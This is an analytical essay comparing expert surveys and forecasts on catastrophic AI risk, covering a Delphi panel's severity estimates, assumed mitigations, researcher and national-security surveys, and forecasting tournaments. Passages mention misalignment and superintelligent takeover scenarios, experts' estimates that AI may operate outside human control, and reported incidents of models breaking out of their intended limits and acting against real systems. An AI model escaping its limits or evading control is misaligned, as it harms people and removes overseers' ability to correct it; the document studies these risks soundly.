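Saeri and colleagues chose their five "most severe" risks by mean severity, but the five scores differ by only 0.05, so one expert's answer could have changed the order. For example, if one of the 68 people who rated competitive dynamics had moved all 100 points from "negligible" to "catastrophic", its mean severity would have risen by 4/68, or about 0.06.

The order changes when the risks are ranked by chance of catastrophe instead of mean severity. False information, for example, drops from fifth to eighth or lower, since seven risks in the table rank above it. Its mean severity is high because panel members expected it to cause serious harm short of catastrophe.

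Members thought that false information was much less likely than dangerous capabilities to become catastrophic, but that it would do slightly more harm if it stopped short of catastrophe. For false information, catastrophe (level 5) has a probability of 0.128, so it contributes 5 × 0.128 = 0.64 to the mean severity. The other four levels contribute the remaining 2.80. Dividing 2.80 by their combined probability of 0.872 gives an average severity of 3.2 for outcomes short of catastrophe. The same calculation for dangerous capabilities gives 3.1.

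A third possible measure is the chance of at least "substantial" harm. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the panel's answers, plots this measure against mean severity. In its worked example, a risk has a 5% chance of catastrophe but a 50% chance of at least substantial harm. A consumer protection official might reasonably rank such a risk above one with a higher chance of catastrophe but a lower chance of ordinary harm.

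The ranking of the five risks by chance of catastrophe is also uncertain, because their 95% intervals are so wide that all five include 17.5%. The risks may still differ, since intervals can overlap even when the difference between two averages is fairly clear.

A better check is to use the published intervals to estimate the uncertainty in the difference itself. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is 8.7 percentage points, with a margin of about 6.6, so a different sample of similar experts would probably have put them in the same order. The gap between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics is 4.9 points, with a margin of about 6.7, so that order could easily have been reversed. These margins assume that different experts rated each risk. Some rated both, so the true margins are probably somewhat smaller.

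The intervals support a rough grouping, with the two leading risks (dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks) above false information. They don't establish which of the two is greater, or whether either is more likely to be catastrophic than power centralisation. Among the risks with intervals in the table, the four with averages above 16% have intervals entirely above 10%, while the interval for false information extends below 10%.

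### The risks that concerned members most

The whole panel, not only the specialists in each risk, could choose up to three risks that concerned them most.

Just over a quarter of the panel (26.8%) chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Power centralisation followed with 23.5%, then disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities each received 21.6%. If every member had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, roughly half the share that chose weapons and cyberattacks.

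Competitive dynamics and false information are among the five most severe risks but not the five most common concerns. The biggest mismatch the researchers highlight is overreliance and unsafe use, which ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. They suggest that some risks outside panel members' own fields may have seemed especially vivid, or that members may have cared about harms the severity scale does not capture.

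The comments support the second explanation. One member feared that people would gradually hand their judgement over to AI in healthcare, education and government, and that this would be very hard to reverse. None of the scale's ten kinds of harm covers a loss of human judgement.

Members also had different reasons for their choices. The member who chose overreliance had excluded risks, such as data leaks, that better safeguards would probably reduce soon. Another weighed each risk's likelihood against its potential harm. A third chose loss of human agency partly because they expected others to neglect it. These are all sensible ways to set priorities, but because members used different criteria, the percentages do not measure the likelihood of catastrophe.

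Weapons and cyberattacks, along with power centralisation, rank near the top on both questions, which strengthens the case for giving them priority. Their ranking does not depend entirely on the severity scale or on the views of specialists in those risks.

### Why the figures cannot be combined

The eight figures in the table add up to about 138%, so their sum cannot be a probability. MIT Sloan, the business school involved in the study, warned in *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) against combining the panel's estimates into one figure, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

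The two leading risks show the problem. The chance that at least one of two events happens is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term removes the cases that the first two count twice. The panel estimated P(A) and P(B), at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, but the researchers did not ask for P(A and B). The answer depends heavily on that missing number:

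| Assumption | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The two never happen together | 0% | 42.5% |
| They are independent | 4.5% | 38.0% |
| They share 15 percentage points | 15% | 27.5% |
| Every weapons catastrophe is also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe | 21% | 21.5% |

Adding the two figures assumes the case in the first row, while multiplying them to find the chance of both assumes the case in the second. Neither case is realistic, because the same AI-designed virus could fall into both categories.

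The double counting gets worse with more categories. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, regulators fail to intervene, and a terrorist uses the model to start a pandemic. That pandemic could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, so adding the four estimates could count it four times.

The 120 experts who rated dangerous capabilities should, on average, put the chance of at least one AI catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% or more, because a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is also an AI catastrophe. How much more depends on how likely they think the other risks are to cause separate catastrophes, which the survey did not ask.

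## How assumed mitigations changed the panel's estimates

The estimates so far assume that organisations and governments add no new AI safeguards. The panel also answered the severity question assuming "pragmatic mitigations", and gave lower estimates. The number of risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five, although none of the 24 fell below 5%.

### What members had to imagine

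Saeri and colleagues described the scenario in one sentence, telling members to assume that organisations and governments "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The survey did not specify any laws, safety techniques or budgets.

The researchers deliberately kept the description short. A budget, such as a percentage of GDP, might have focused members on a number whose practical meaning was unclear even to specialists. A detailed list of policies would have included political assumptions that some members might reject. With no description, some would have imagined the best possible response and others the worst. The six experts who tested the survey took the phrase to mean realistic steps in the near future, as the researchers intended.

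Although the panel members agreed on that much, they imagined very different plans. For dangerous capabilities, one member imagined controls on the computing power used to train AI, compulsory tests before release and incident reporting. For misalignment, another relied on "AI control" (limiting the damage a system can do even if its goals are bad) and expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress. A member who rated loss of human agency imagined labels showing where content came from, the removal of harmful material, and screens that let users choose between services. Slowing AI progress is a far bigger step than adding a choice screen, and the researchers concede that such differences make the comparison between the two scenarios noisier.

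The term "cost-effective" was also ambiguous. One member took it to mean cheap, and objected that the nuclear industry does not cut costs on safety and that AI needs a similar approach. But the term can also mean worth the money, which would allow very expensive measures. On this reading, the scenario includes more mitigation for experts who think the risk is greater. An expert who sees a 20% chance of losing $100 billion expects to lose $20 billion, and could justify spending up to $10 billion to halve that chance. An expert who puts the chance at 2% could justify only $1 billion.

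### How far the estimates fell

Mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, with a median fall of 0.44. For the five most severe risks, mean severity fell from about 3.5 to about 3, the "substantial" level.

The researchers also compared each member's two answers. For all 24 risks, the second answers were lower than the first so consistently that chance is not a plausible explanation. This is good evidence that the experts expect mitigations to help, but not that the mitigations would work.

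Mean severity can fall without any change in the estimated chance of catastrophe. One member who rated discrimination gave 70 points to "substantial" harm and 30 to "severe" harm under business as usual. With measures such as bias audits and human oversight, the member gave 60 to "substantial" and 20 to "severe". If the other 20 points went to "minor" harm, the member's mean severity fell from 3.3 to 3.0, while their estimated chance of catastrophe stayed at zero.

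The next table shows the chance of catastrophe for the seven risks with published figures for both scenarios. The mitigated figure for false information and both figures for environmental harm come from PPC Land. The estimate for inequality and unemployment was 11% with mitigations, but we can't calculate how far it fell without an exact starting figure.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the original risk | Fall needed to reach 10% |
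|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 | 44% | 53% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% | 52% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% | 44% |
| Environmental harm | about 17% | 12% | 5 | 29% | 41% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% | 41% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 | 58% | 40% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 5.8 | 45% | 22% |

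The order of the risks depends on how we measure the fall in the estimates. In percentage points, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities fell most, by nearly 10 points each, and false information had the second-smallest fall. As a share of the original risk, competitive dynamics fell much more than the rest, and false information had the third-largest fall, just above dangerous capabilities. Environmental harm fell least on both measures.

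Some of these differences are too small to rely on. The figures with mitigations are rounded to whole numbers, so 12% could be from 11.5% to 12.5%. The proportional cut could therefore be from 42% to 47% for dangerous capabilities and from 41% to 49% for false information. Rounding could change the order of the four risks with cuts between 43% and 47%, but competitive dynamics would still have the largest cut, at least 55%, and environmental harm the smallest, at most 34%.

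Percentage points are the better measure for someone who wants to prevent as many catastrophes as possible. If the panel were right, mitigations would prevent a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities in nine or ten out of every 100 five-year periods like this one, but a catastrophe from false information in only about six. The proportional cut better shows what share of a risk the experts think mitigations can remove.

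A percentage fall in the average estimate can mislead because it depends most on the experts who started with high estimates. Suppose nine experts give a risk 2% both with and without the assumed mitigations, and a tenth lowers their estimate from 60% to 30%. The average falls from 7.8% to 4.8%, a cut of 38%, even though nine of the ten thought the mitigations would make no difference.

### Why the larger risks fell further

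The largest falls in points were mostly in risks with high starting estimates. Saeri and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: experts may think pragmatic measures work better against these risks, mitigations may already be under way for them, or the estimates may have had more room to fall.

Even if mitigations work equally well against every risk, higher estimates fall by more percentage points. If panel members halved all their estimates, a 20% risk would fall by 10 points and an 8% risk by 4. Since every estimate stayed at 5% or above, any that started below 10% must have fallen by less than 5 points.

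Differences in starting estimates don't fully explain why some estimates fell more than others. Competitive dynamics and environmental harm both started at about 17%, but the estimate for competitive dynamics fell by almost twice as many percentage points. Experts may consider races between companies easier to control than environmental damage. The gap could also reflect which experts answered, since 68 rated competitive dynamics and only 34 rated environmental harm.

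The suggestion that mitigations are already under way is harder to interpret. Safeguards that companies already use belong in the business-as-usual scenario, so they should lower the first estimate and make the fall smaller. They could make it larger only if members left them out of the first estimate and included them in the second. If a company already tests whether its models can help with weapons and plans to test more thoroughly next year, members could reasonably have put the extra testing in either scenario.

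The researchers say their design cannot distinguish between these explanations. For each risk, they asked panel members how severe the harm would be in each scenario, but not how easy the risk was to reduce or which safeguards the members had already taken into account.

### Why five risks stayed above 10%

With mitigations assumed, the estimates for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment all stayed above 10%. These are not necessarily the five hardest risks to reduce, because the starting estimates differed. The estimate for dangerous capabilities had to fall by 53% to reach 10%, while the estimate for false information, which started at 12.8%, had to fall by only 22%. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by 44%, which would have taken it to about 7% if it had also started at 12.8%.

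Members mostly described technical obstacles to reducing the risk from dangerous capabilities. One member expected the potential for catastrophic misuse to remain even with safety measures, because dangerous capabilities are hard to predict. The member who imagined controls on computing power also expected considerable risk to remain as models spread. A developer can restrict a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

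Cyberattacks pose a similar problem, because defenders must stop attacks they have never seen. The member who compared cyberattacks to earthquakes thought the pragmatic response was for attackers and defenders to have equally capable AI, but still expected new kinds of attack to cause catastrophic losses. Better recovery is valuable, but it may not reduce the chance of catastrophe on the panel's scale if losses still exceed $100 billion.

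The obstacles to reducing power centralisation are mainly economic and political. One member called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it, and can use those profits to strengthen their position. Another pointed out that pragmatic mitigations "target safety, not competition", and that competition law works slowly. A third thought that reversing the concentration of the stock market would take regulation on an unprecedented scale.

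Inequality and unemployment also lie largely outside AI developers' control. One member described inequality as deeply entrenched, and expected automation to take some people's jobs while enriching those who own AI systems. Another argued that chatbot makers should not be responsible for protecting call-centre workers, just as solar panel makers are not responsible for coal miners. This member placed that duty on employers who adopt the technology, or on unions and governments.

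On environmental harm, one member expected large data centres to keep using more energy and other resources. PPC Land adds that competition drives AI companies to build data centres faster than regulators can respond, and that large technology companies have weakened their climate commitments as their demand for power has grown.

Saeri and colleagues attribute much of the persistence to such economic and political forces, which they think call for competition policy and labour protections as well as technical safeguards. PPC Land goes further, arguing that none of the five risks is mainly a technical problem. This is truer of power centralisation, inequality and environmental harm than of the other two. Saeri and colleagues note that developers can reduce several risks at once by protecting a model from theft or by filtering its inputs and outputs.

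Competitive dynamics had the largest proportional fall in the table, which the economic and political explanation does not easily account for. Saeri and colleagues argue that a company that slows down to invest in safety pays the full cost, while the whole of society shares the benefit. That should make races hard to stop with pragmatic measures.

A race is dangerous because companies and governments neglect safety, but members had to assume that both were making an effort, so the scenario may have excluded the main problem. The member who wanted AI developers to jointly own an insurance company thought that small nudges from government, such as help with sharing incident reports, could have a large effect. The 7% estimate may therefore measure how much safer a more cooperative world would be, but not how likely rivals are to cooperate.

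Some estimates may also have fallen less with mitigations partly because they include harm that AI did not cause. If 5 of the 17 percentage points for environmental harm were for damage that would happen anyway, AI safeguards could reduce only the other 12. The 5-point fall with mitigations would then be a 42% cut in the part due to AI, close to the cuts for dangerous capabilities and weapons.

How members read the scale could have a similar effect. One member believed that losses from AI-assisted fraud already exceeded the catastrophic threshold and doubted that even expensive measures could bring them below it within five years. Anyone with this view would give a high chance of catastrophe in both scenarios, which would reduce the average fall in the estimates.

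### Asking the same expert twice

Each member gave estimates for both scenarios, which may have encouraged lower answers for the scenario with mitigations. An expert who gave a risk 20% both under business as usual and with mitigations would imply that the mitigations are useless, and might avoid this by simply subtracting a round number.

One panel member suspected this after noticing that their estimates for overreliance had shifted by about five percentage points, and asked how much bias there was in "suggesting a shift of a round number like 5-10%". The member who rated loss of human agency put the probability of catastrophe at exactly 10% under business as usual and 5% with mitigations. That may have been a considered judgement, but a routine discount could have produced the same figures.

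The panel's comments on misalignment were more pessimistic than its estimates. According to the AI-written summary that members saw in the third round, most comments on mitigations were sceptical. One expert expected mitigations to reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount", and another said that researchers had "no unified theory" of how AI systems develop goals of their own. Yet the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell by nearly half when mitigations were assumed. The summary came with only 12 comments, while 125 experts rated the risk, so the sceptics may not have been typical.

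Mean severity also fell by surprisingly similar amounts for 24 such different risks, much as it would have if members had taken about half a level off every rating. The estimated chances of catastrophe suggest otherwise, because the proportional cuts in the table range from 29% to 58%. A uniform reduction could explain part of the average fall, but probably not the whole difference between competitive dynamics and environmental harm.

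Experts differ widely in how worried they are, and asking the same people about both scenarios removes those differences by comparing each expert with themselves. If the researchers had instead split the 120 experts on dangerous capabilities into two groups of 60 and asked each group about one scenario, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 9.5 percentage points. This estimate is based on the published interval for business as usual and assumes that answers were equally spread in both groups. The margin would have been as large as the fall itself, so the study would have needed many more experts to measure the fall well.

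An easier check would have been to add a third scenario with a mitigation that experts consider worthless. Any fall in the experts' estimates under that scenario would show roughly how much of the original fall came from the way the researchers asked the question.

### Which measures, and at what cost

Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel which mitigations would work, which ones governments or companies should adopt, or how much they would cost. They list this among the study's main limitations.

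As a result, nobody can divide the 9.5-point fall for dangerous capabilities among particular safeguards. The member who imagined controls on computing power, compulsory tests and incident reporting may have expected the tests to produce nearly all of the reduction, or almost none. A government that could adopt only one of these measures could not tell from these estimates which to choose.

The size of the falls is also a poor guide to spending without the costs of the mitigations. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell more than the one for environmental harm. But if, hypothetically, the mitigations cost $50 billion for dangerous capabilities and $1 billion for environmental harm, each billion dollars would lower the estimates by 0.19 and 5 percentage points respectively.

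Mitigations can also have side effects. For example, restricting access to powerful models might hinder terrorists but strengthen the few companies that keep access. Panel members rated each risk separately, and the researchers did not ask them to weigh such trade-offs.

Saeri and colleagues say these gaps matter because different risks may need different responses. If a risk is potentially catastrophic and nobody can reduce it, the best option may be to restrict the use of AI, pause development of the most advanced models, or help society adapt. A moderate risk with an easy fix might deserve attention sooner than its ranking suggests. The researchers propose another Delphi study in which experts would rate how effective and practical mitigations are. In other studies, researchers have asked experts to rate individual measures or to make forecasts that assume named safeguards.

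### Where policy since the survey belongs

Governments and companies have changed their policies since the panel finished in November 2025, but it is unclear which scenario the changes belong to. The survey defined business as usual by "existing practices". MIT Sloan describes the same scenario as following "current trajectories", and Burnham refers to "current paths". The survey's wording is slightly narrower, because a path can include steps that people have planned but not yet taken.

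Panel members could have counted some of the European Union's AI Act as either business as usual or a new mitigation. Its rules for general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025, a month before the first round, so they were clearly business as usual. But its rules for high-risk uses were not due until August 2026, so members could have counted them either way. In May 2026, European negotiators agreed to delay those rules until 2027, according to PPC Land. Members who had counted them as business as usual had therefore assumed that the protection would arrive earlier than is now planned.

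Voluntary agreements are even harder to classify. Suppose that, after the survey, several leading AI companies promised a government that they would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by a fixed date.

The agreement would look like an additional mitigation, because the companies would not yet have made these promises when the panel answered. However, Saeri and colleagues note that AI companies' voluntary self-governance had already led much of the effort to manage AI risks, so another voluntary agreement could be a continuation of business as usual. The wording of the mitigation scenario doesn't settle which it is, because it refers to efforts and not results, and hiring an auditor is an effort even if the company ignores the auditor's advice.

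Even if such an agreement counted as mitigation, it would not justify lowering the panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%. The agreement would cover only the companies that signed it, while the mitigation scenario covers organisations and governments in general. The world may now be somewhere between the two scenarios, but we can't tell where from the survey.

Nor did the panel estimate how likely each scenario was. An expert who thought the two were equally likely, and ruled out anything else, would combine the averages for dangerous capabilities like this:

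(0.5 × 21.5%) + (0.5 × 12%) = 16.75%

An expert who gave mitigations a one-in-five chance would get 19.6%. Without these weights, neither of the panel's figures is a forecast of what will happen by 2030.

MIT Sloan reports that the team will next study public documents from AI developers and other large companies to see whether the companies' response matches the experts' level of concern. The study could show how much practice has changed since 2025. The researchers would also have to specify which efforts count as pragmatic before they could say how much of the mitigation scenario has come true.

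## What wider surveys of researchers and security specialists add

Other surveys covered people the Delphi panel barely included, such as former government security officials and machine-learning researchers with no special interest in risk. Unlike the panellists, they answered only once and did not see anyone else's answers.

### What machine-learning researchers feared in 2023

In October 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. Grace, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that 2,778 took part, a 15% response rate. The respondents, who answered before today's coding agents existed, expected AI to have at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. AI Impacts repeated the survey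 in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* lists those results only as "coming soon".

About half of the respondents rated 11 scenarios by how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. These five caused the most concern:

| Scenario | Share who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| Manipulation of public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
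| Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations | 73% |
| Worse economic inequality | 71% |

False information was the top concern here, whereas the Delphi panel thought it less likely to be catastrophic than weapons or dangerous capabilities. The two results are compatible. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario can cause concern because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both. Someone could be more concerned about deepfakes, which are almost certain to spread, than about an engineered virus that probably won't appear but could kill millions.

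When the Delphi panel answered a similarly loose question about its top concerns, disinformation came third, so part of the difference between the rankings probably comes from the questions rather than the experts.

### How wording changed the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome

AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later in the survey, each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

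| Outcome | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of such machines is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

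Some of these averages are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its mean estimate was 3.2 percentage points higher, and its median was twice as high. The published spread of answers implies a margin of error of about 2.3 points on the difference in means, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Describing a specific cause may have raised the estimates by making extinction easier to imagine.

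The 9% is also surprisingly low, because "extremely bad" outcomes include extinction and so should be at least as likely as extinction alone. Respondents had to assign probability to good outcomes in the same answer, which may have reminded them of other possibilities.

The trend also depends on the question, as the mean estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, while the mean for extinction from AI advances rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey.

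According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the 2023 survey all reported some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But respondents were widely split, and depending on the question, 38% to 51% of them gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

Because the response rate was low, worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Respondents who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. This is good evidence that the 5% was not produced by researchers already worried about AI, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the subject.

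### Dividing one catastrophe among several causes

In 2021, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett instead asked researchers who specialised in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Respondents then divided 100% among five explanations and an "other" category. Three explanations involved misaligned AI, and the other two were war and misuse. Of the 135 researchers invited, 75 replied.

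These answers are conditional on an existential catastrophe happening, so they don't show how likely one is. If a researcher gave war 12% and thought the overall chance of an existential catastrophe was 10%, their estimate for a catastrophe caused by an AI-related war would be 1.2%.

Most researchers thought some of the five explanations were more likely than others, even though the median for each was between 10% and 12.5%. Each explanation received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 77% of respondents gave at least one explanation 5% or less.

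The average distance between individual answers and the group's average was 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the explanation. It would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different answer, so they were between a third and two-thirds of the way to complete polarisation. Their confidence was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

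Close averages in the Delphi study, such as those for environmental harm and misalignment, could hide similar disagreements.

"Other" had the highest median, at 20%, and most of the scenarios respondents listed under it had never been described publicly. A short list of risks can therefore miss much of what worries specialists. The Delphi panel's 24 categories were less likely to miss such concerns, but they overlapped more.

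The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%. In the Delphi study, several other risks had estimates similar to or higher than the one for misalignment. Different definitions of catastrophe probably explain some of this. A cyberattack that costs $100 billion meets the Delphi panel's threshold but would not permanently ruin humanity's future, whereas an AI system that seized control might. The 2021 respondents also came from a field that has long concentrated on misalignment, although 69% of them had become less worried about the best-known misalignment scenario, in which a superintelligent system takes over.

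### What national-security specialists fear

Few members of the Delphi panel worked in government. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 specialists, 87% of whom were serving or had served in the American government. The specialists' experience covered defence, diplomacy, intelligence, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey between April and July 2026. Two of the paper's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute.

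The team sent 350 invitations through professional contacts and asked participants to suggest others, so the sample may over-represent people who already considered AI important. All respondents were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the work.

Respondents ranked the three greatest threats from AI to American national security. Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, was in the top three for 72% of them, and automated disinformation for 51%. Security flaws in AI systems were in the top three for 39%, as was the gradual handover of human decisions to AI.

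This order is close to the Delphi panel's ranking of top concerns, which also put weapons and cyberattacks first and disinformation near the top. The percentages are not comparable, because the Delphi panel chose from 24 narrower risks, which spread its votes more thinly. The main difference is that the Delphi panel ranked power centralisation second, while the security specialists did not place it among their leading threats. The wording may explain this, since a few American companies could gain enormous power without threatening the United States from outside.

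The two groups also agree about which sectors are exposed. Saeri and colleagues' panel rated 14 sectors of the economy and placed information and national security among the most vulnerable.

"Adversarial misuse" combines biological and cyber weapons, as the Delphi panel's category does, so the 72% doesn't show which worried people more. Twenty-five respondents, mostly specialists in weapons of mass destruction, answered further questions about biology and chemistry. Seventy per cent thought AI already meaningfully raised the risk of biological weapons or would do so within three years. But many argued that designing a pathogen is much easier than growing, storing and spreading it.

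The survey's median estimate of the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Only 26% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Many must therefore have imagined losses of control that did not kill that many people.

The security specialists' estimates for mass deaths are low compared with the Delphi panel's highest estimates for catastrophe, which could mean financial losses alone. Many Delphi members may have been thinking more of expensive disasters than deadly ones, but other differences between the two groups could also explain the gap.

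### Cyberattacks and human control

Forty-two respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered a section on cyberattacks. Of these, 52% rated AI's ability to find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks a "critical" risk. Fewer gave that rating to AI-assisted social engineering, which means tricking people into giving attackers access (35%), or to new attack techniques (23%). With so few respondents, one person's answer changes these figures by more than two percentage points.

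They worried most about attacks that happen faster than defenders can respond, which 70% placed among their top three challenges, while 68% chose the lower skill that attackers would need. Some argued in comments that AI would mainly exploit weaknesses that organisations already have, especially poorly funded water and power companies. Some Delphi members put more weight on attacks that defenders had never seen. Ordinary security measures such as prompt software updates help much less against those attacks than against known weaknesses.

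Although 88% of respondents thought AI would bring significant or transformational improvements in defence, 57% expected the balance to shift towards attackers.

They had little confidence in human oversight. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its task in cyberspace, nobody was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and 48% said it depended entirely on how people had set the system up.

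Most respondents (85%) wanted oversight in place before AI systems gained advanced cyber abilities, yet 92% believed that AI agents could already find software flaws by themselves. Almost all (93%) favoured a regulatory standard, but they split three ways over whether it should be federal, sector-specific, or a mixture.

The survey closed on 15 July 2026. Over the next few weeks, several developers and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed incidents in which advanced AI models had broken out of their intended limits and acted against real systems. The respondents might be less confident now.

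### Rating safeguards one by one

The Delphi panel estimated the combined effect of all "pragmatic mitigations". In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 separate measures that AI developers could take. General-purpose AI means models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. They had invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination. Only six of the 76 who took part worked in industry.

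For each measure, the experts said how strongly they agreed that it would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, threats to public safety such as biological weapons, and discrimination. They could also mark a measure as technically infeasible. At the end, they chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

Uuk and colleagues recommend eight measures that scored well on both questions. The table gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks.

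| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% to 91% |
| Assessing a model's risks before release | 70% to 86% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66% to 75% |
| Outside review of how a company tests for dangerous capabilities | 63% to 83% |
| Independent audits of models before release | 62% to 87% |
| Risk-focused management, such as board risk committees and internal auditors | 59% to 79% |
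| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release when a model crosses them | 51% to 78% |
| Filtering dangerous inputs and outputs | 51% to 84% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts chose independent audits for the combined list, more than chose any other measure. Many experts valued outside scrutiny because a company that assesses its own model has an interest in releasing it. At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. Checking customers' identities drew the most doubt, with 9% considering it infeasible.

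The national-security specialists also favoured testing. Roughly three-quarters rated model testing and evaluation four or five out of five for reducing catastrophic risk (the report gives both 74% and 79%). International coordination came last, with 44% giving it those scores, although 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms-control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. They may have thought cooperation would help but doubted that countries would cooperate.

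### Why "effective" does not mean a large reduction in risk

The percentages in the table show the share of experts who agreed, not how much risk each expert thought a measure would remove. Suppose a risk is 20%. Ten experts think incident reports would reduce it to 19%. Six of them think audits would halve it, and the other four think audits would have no effect. Incident reports would get 100% agreement and audits only 60%, but the average expected reduction would be 1 percentage point for incident reports and 6 for audits.

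The effects of several measures can't simply be added up either. Risk assessments and independent audits are both meant to find dangerous abilities before release, so an audit adds little if the assessment has already prevented a dangerous model's release. Other measures, such as incident reporting, prevent harm only if someone acts on the results, and one expert warned that too many reports could overwhelm the people who receive them.

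The ratings are also optimistic by design. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that each measure was legally required, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator supervised them. This separates a measure's value from the difficulty of implementing it, but several experts objected that implementation was the main problem. The researchers add that agreement was not an endorsement, since they did not ask respondents to weigh the costs.

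The ratings are based on a good regulator and full compliance, which is more than the Delphi panel's mitigation scenario included, so they can't be used to work out how much each safeguard lowered the panel's estimates. However, the panel gave AI developers and governments the main responsibility for addressing most risks, which supports the choice to study legal duties on developers.

The overlap is smaller for the five risks that the Delphi panel still put above 10% with mitigations. The four risks that Uuk and colleagues studied cover weapons and cyberattacks, and many of the dangers from AI's capabilities, but not unemployment, environmental harm or the concentration of economic power. Few of the 27 measures would do much about those last three.

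## What forecasting tournaments and panels estimate

Many of the answers in these surveys can't be proved right or wrong, because no event will settle whether a danger deserved "substantial" concern. Forecasting researchers ask about outcomes that can be checked, such as how much money Americans will report losing to cybercrime in 2031. They put the same questions to AI experts and superforecasters and ask for written reasons.

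Forecasters give far lower estimates for the worst AI disasters than the Delphi panel does. In mid-2026, experts on one forecasting panel gave a 0.3% chance that AI would cause the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2030. The Delphi panel's highest average estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 was 21.5%. The actual disagreement between the two groups may be much smaller than this gap.

### The 2022 tournament

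From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts made forecasts about threats to humanity. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams, revised them over four stages and could win prizes for giving persuasive reasons for them.

Accuracy is hard to reward when a question won't be resolved until 2100, so for long-range questions the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for predicting other forecasters' answers. If skilled forecasters tend to be right, the best way to predict their answers is to work out the truth, but the method also rewards participants for repeating any mistake those forecasters share.

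| Median forecast | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but less than six times theirs for 2100. Both groups thought most of the risk would come after 2030.

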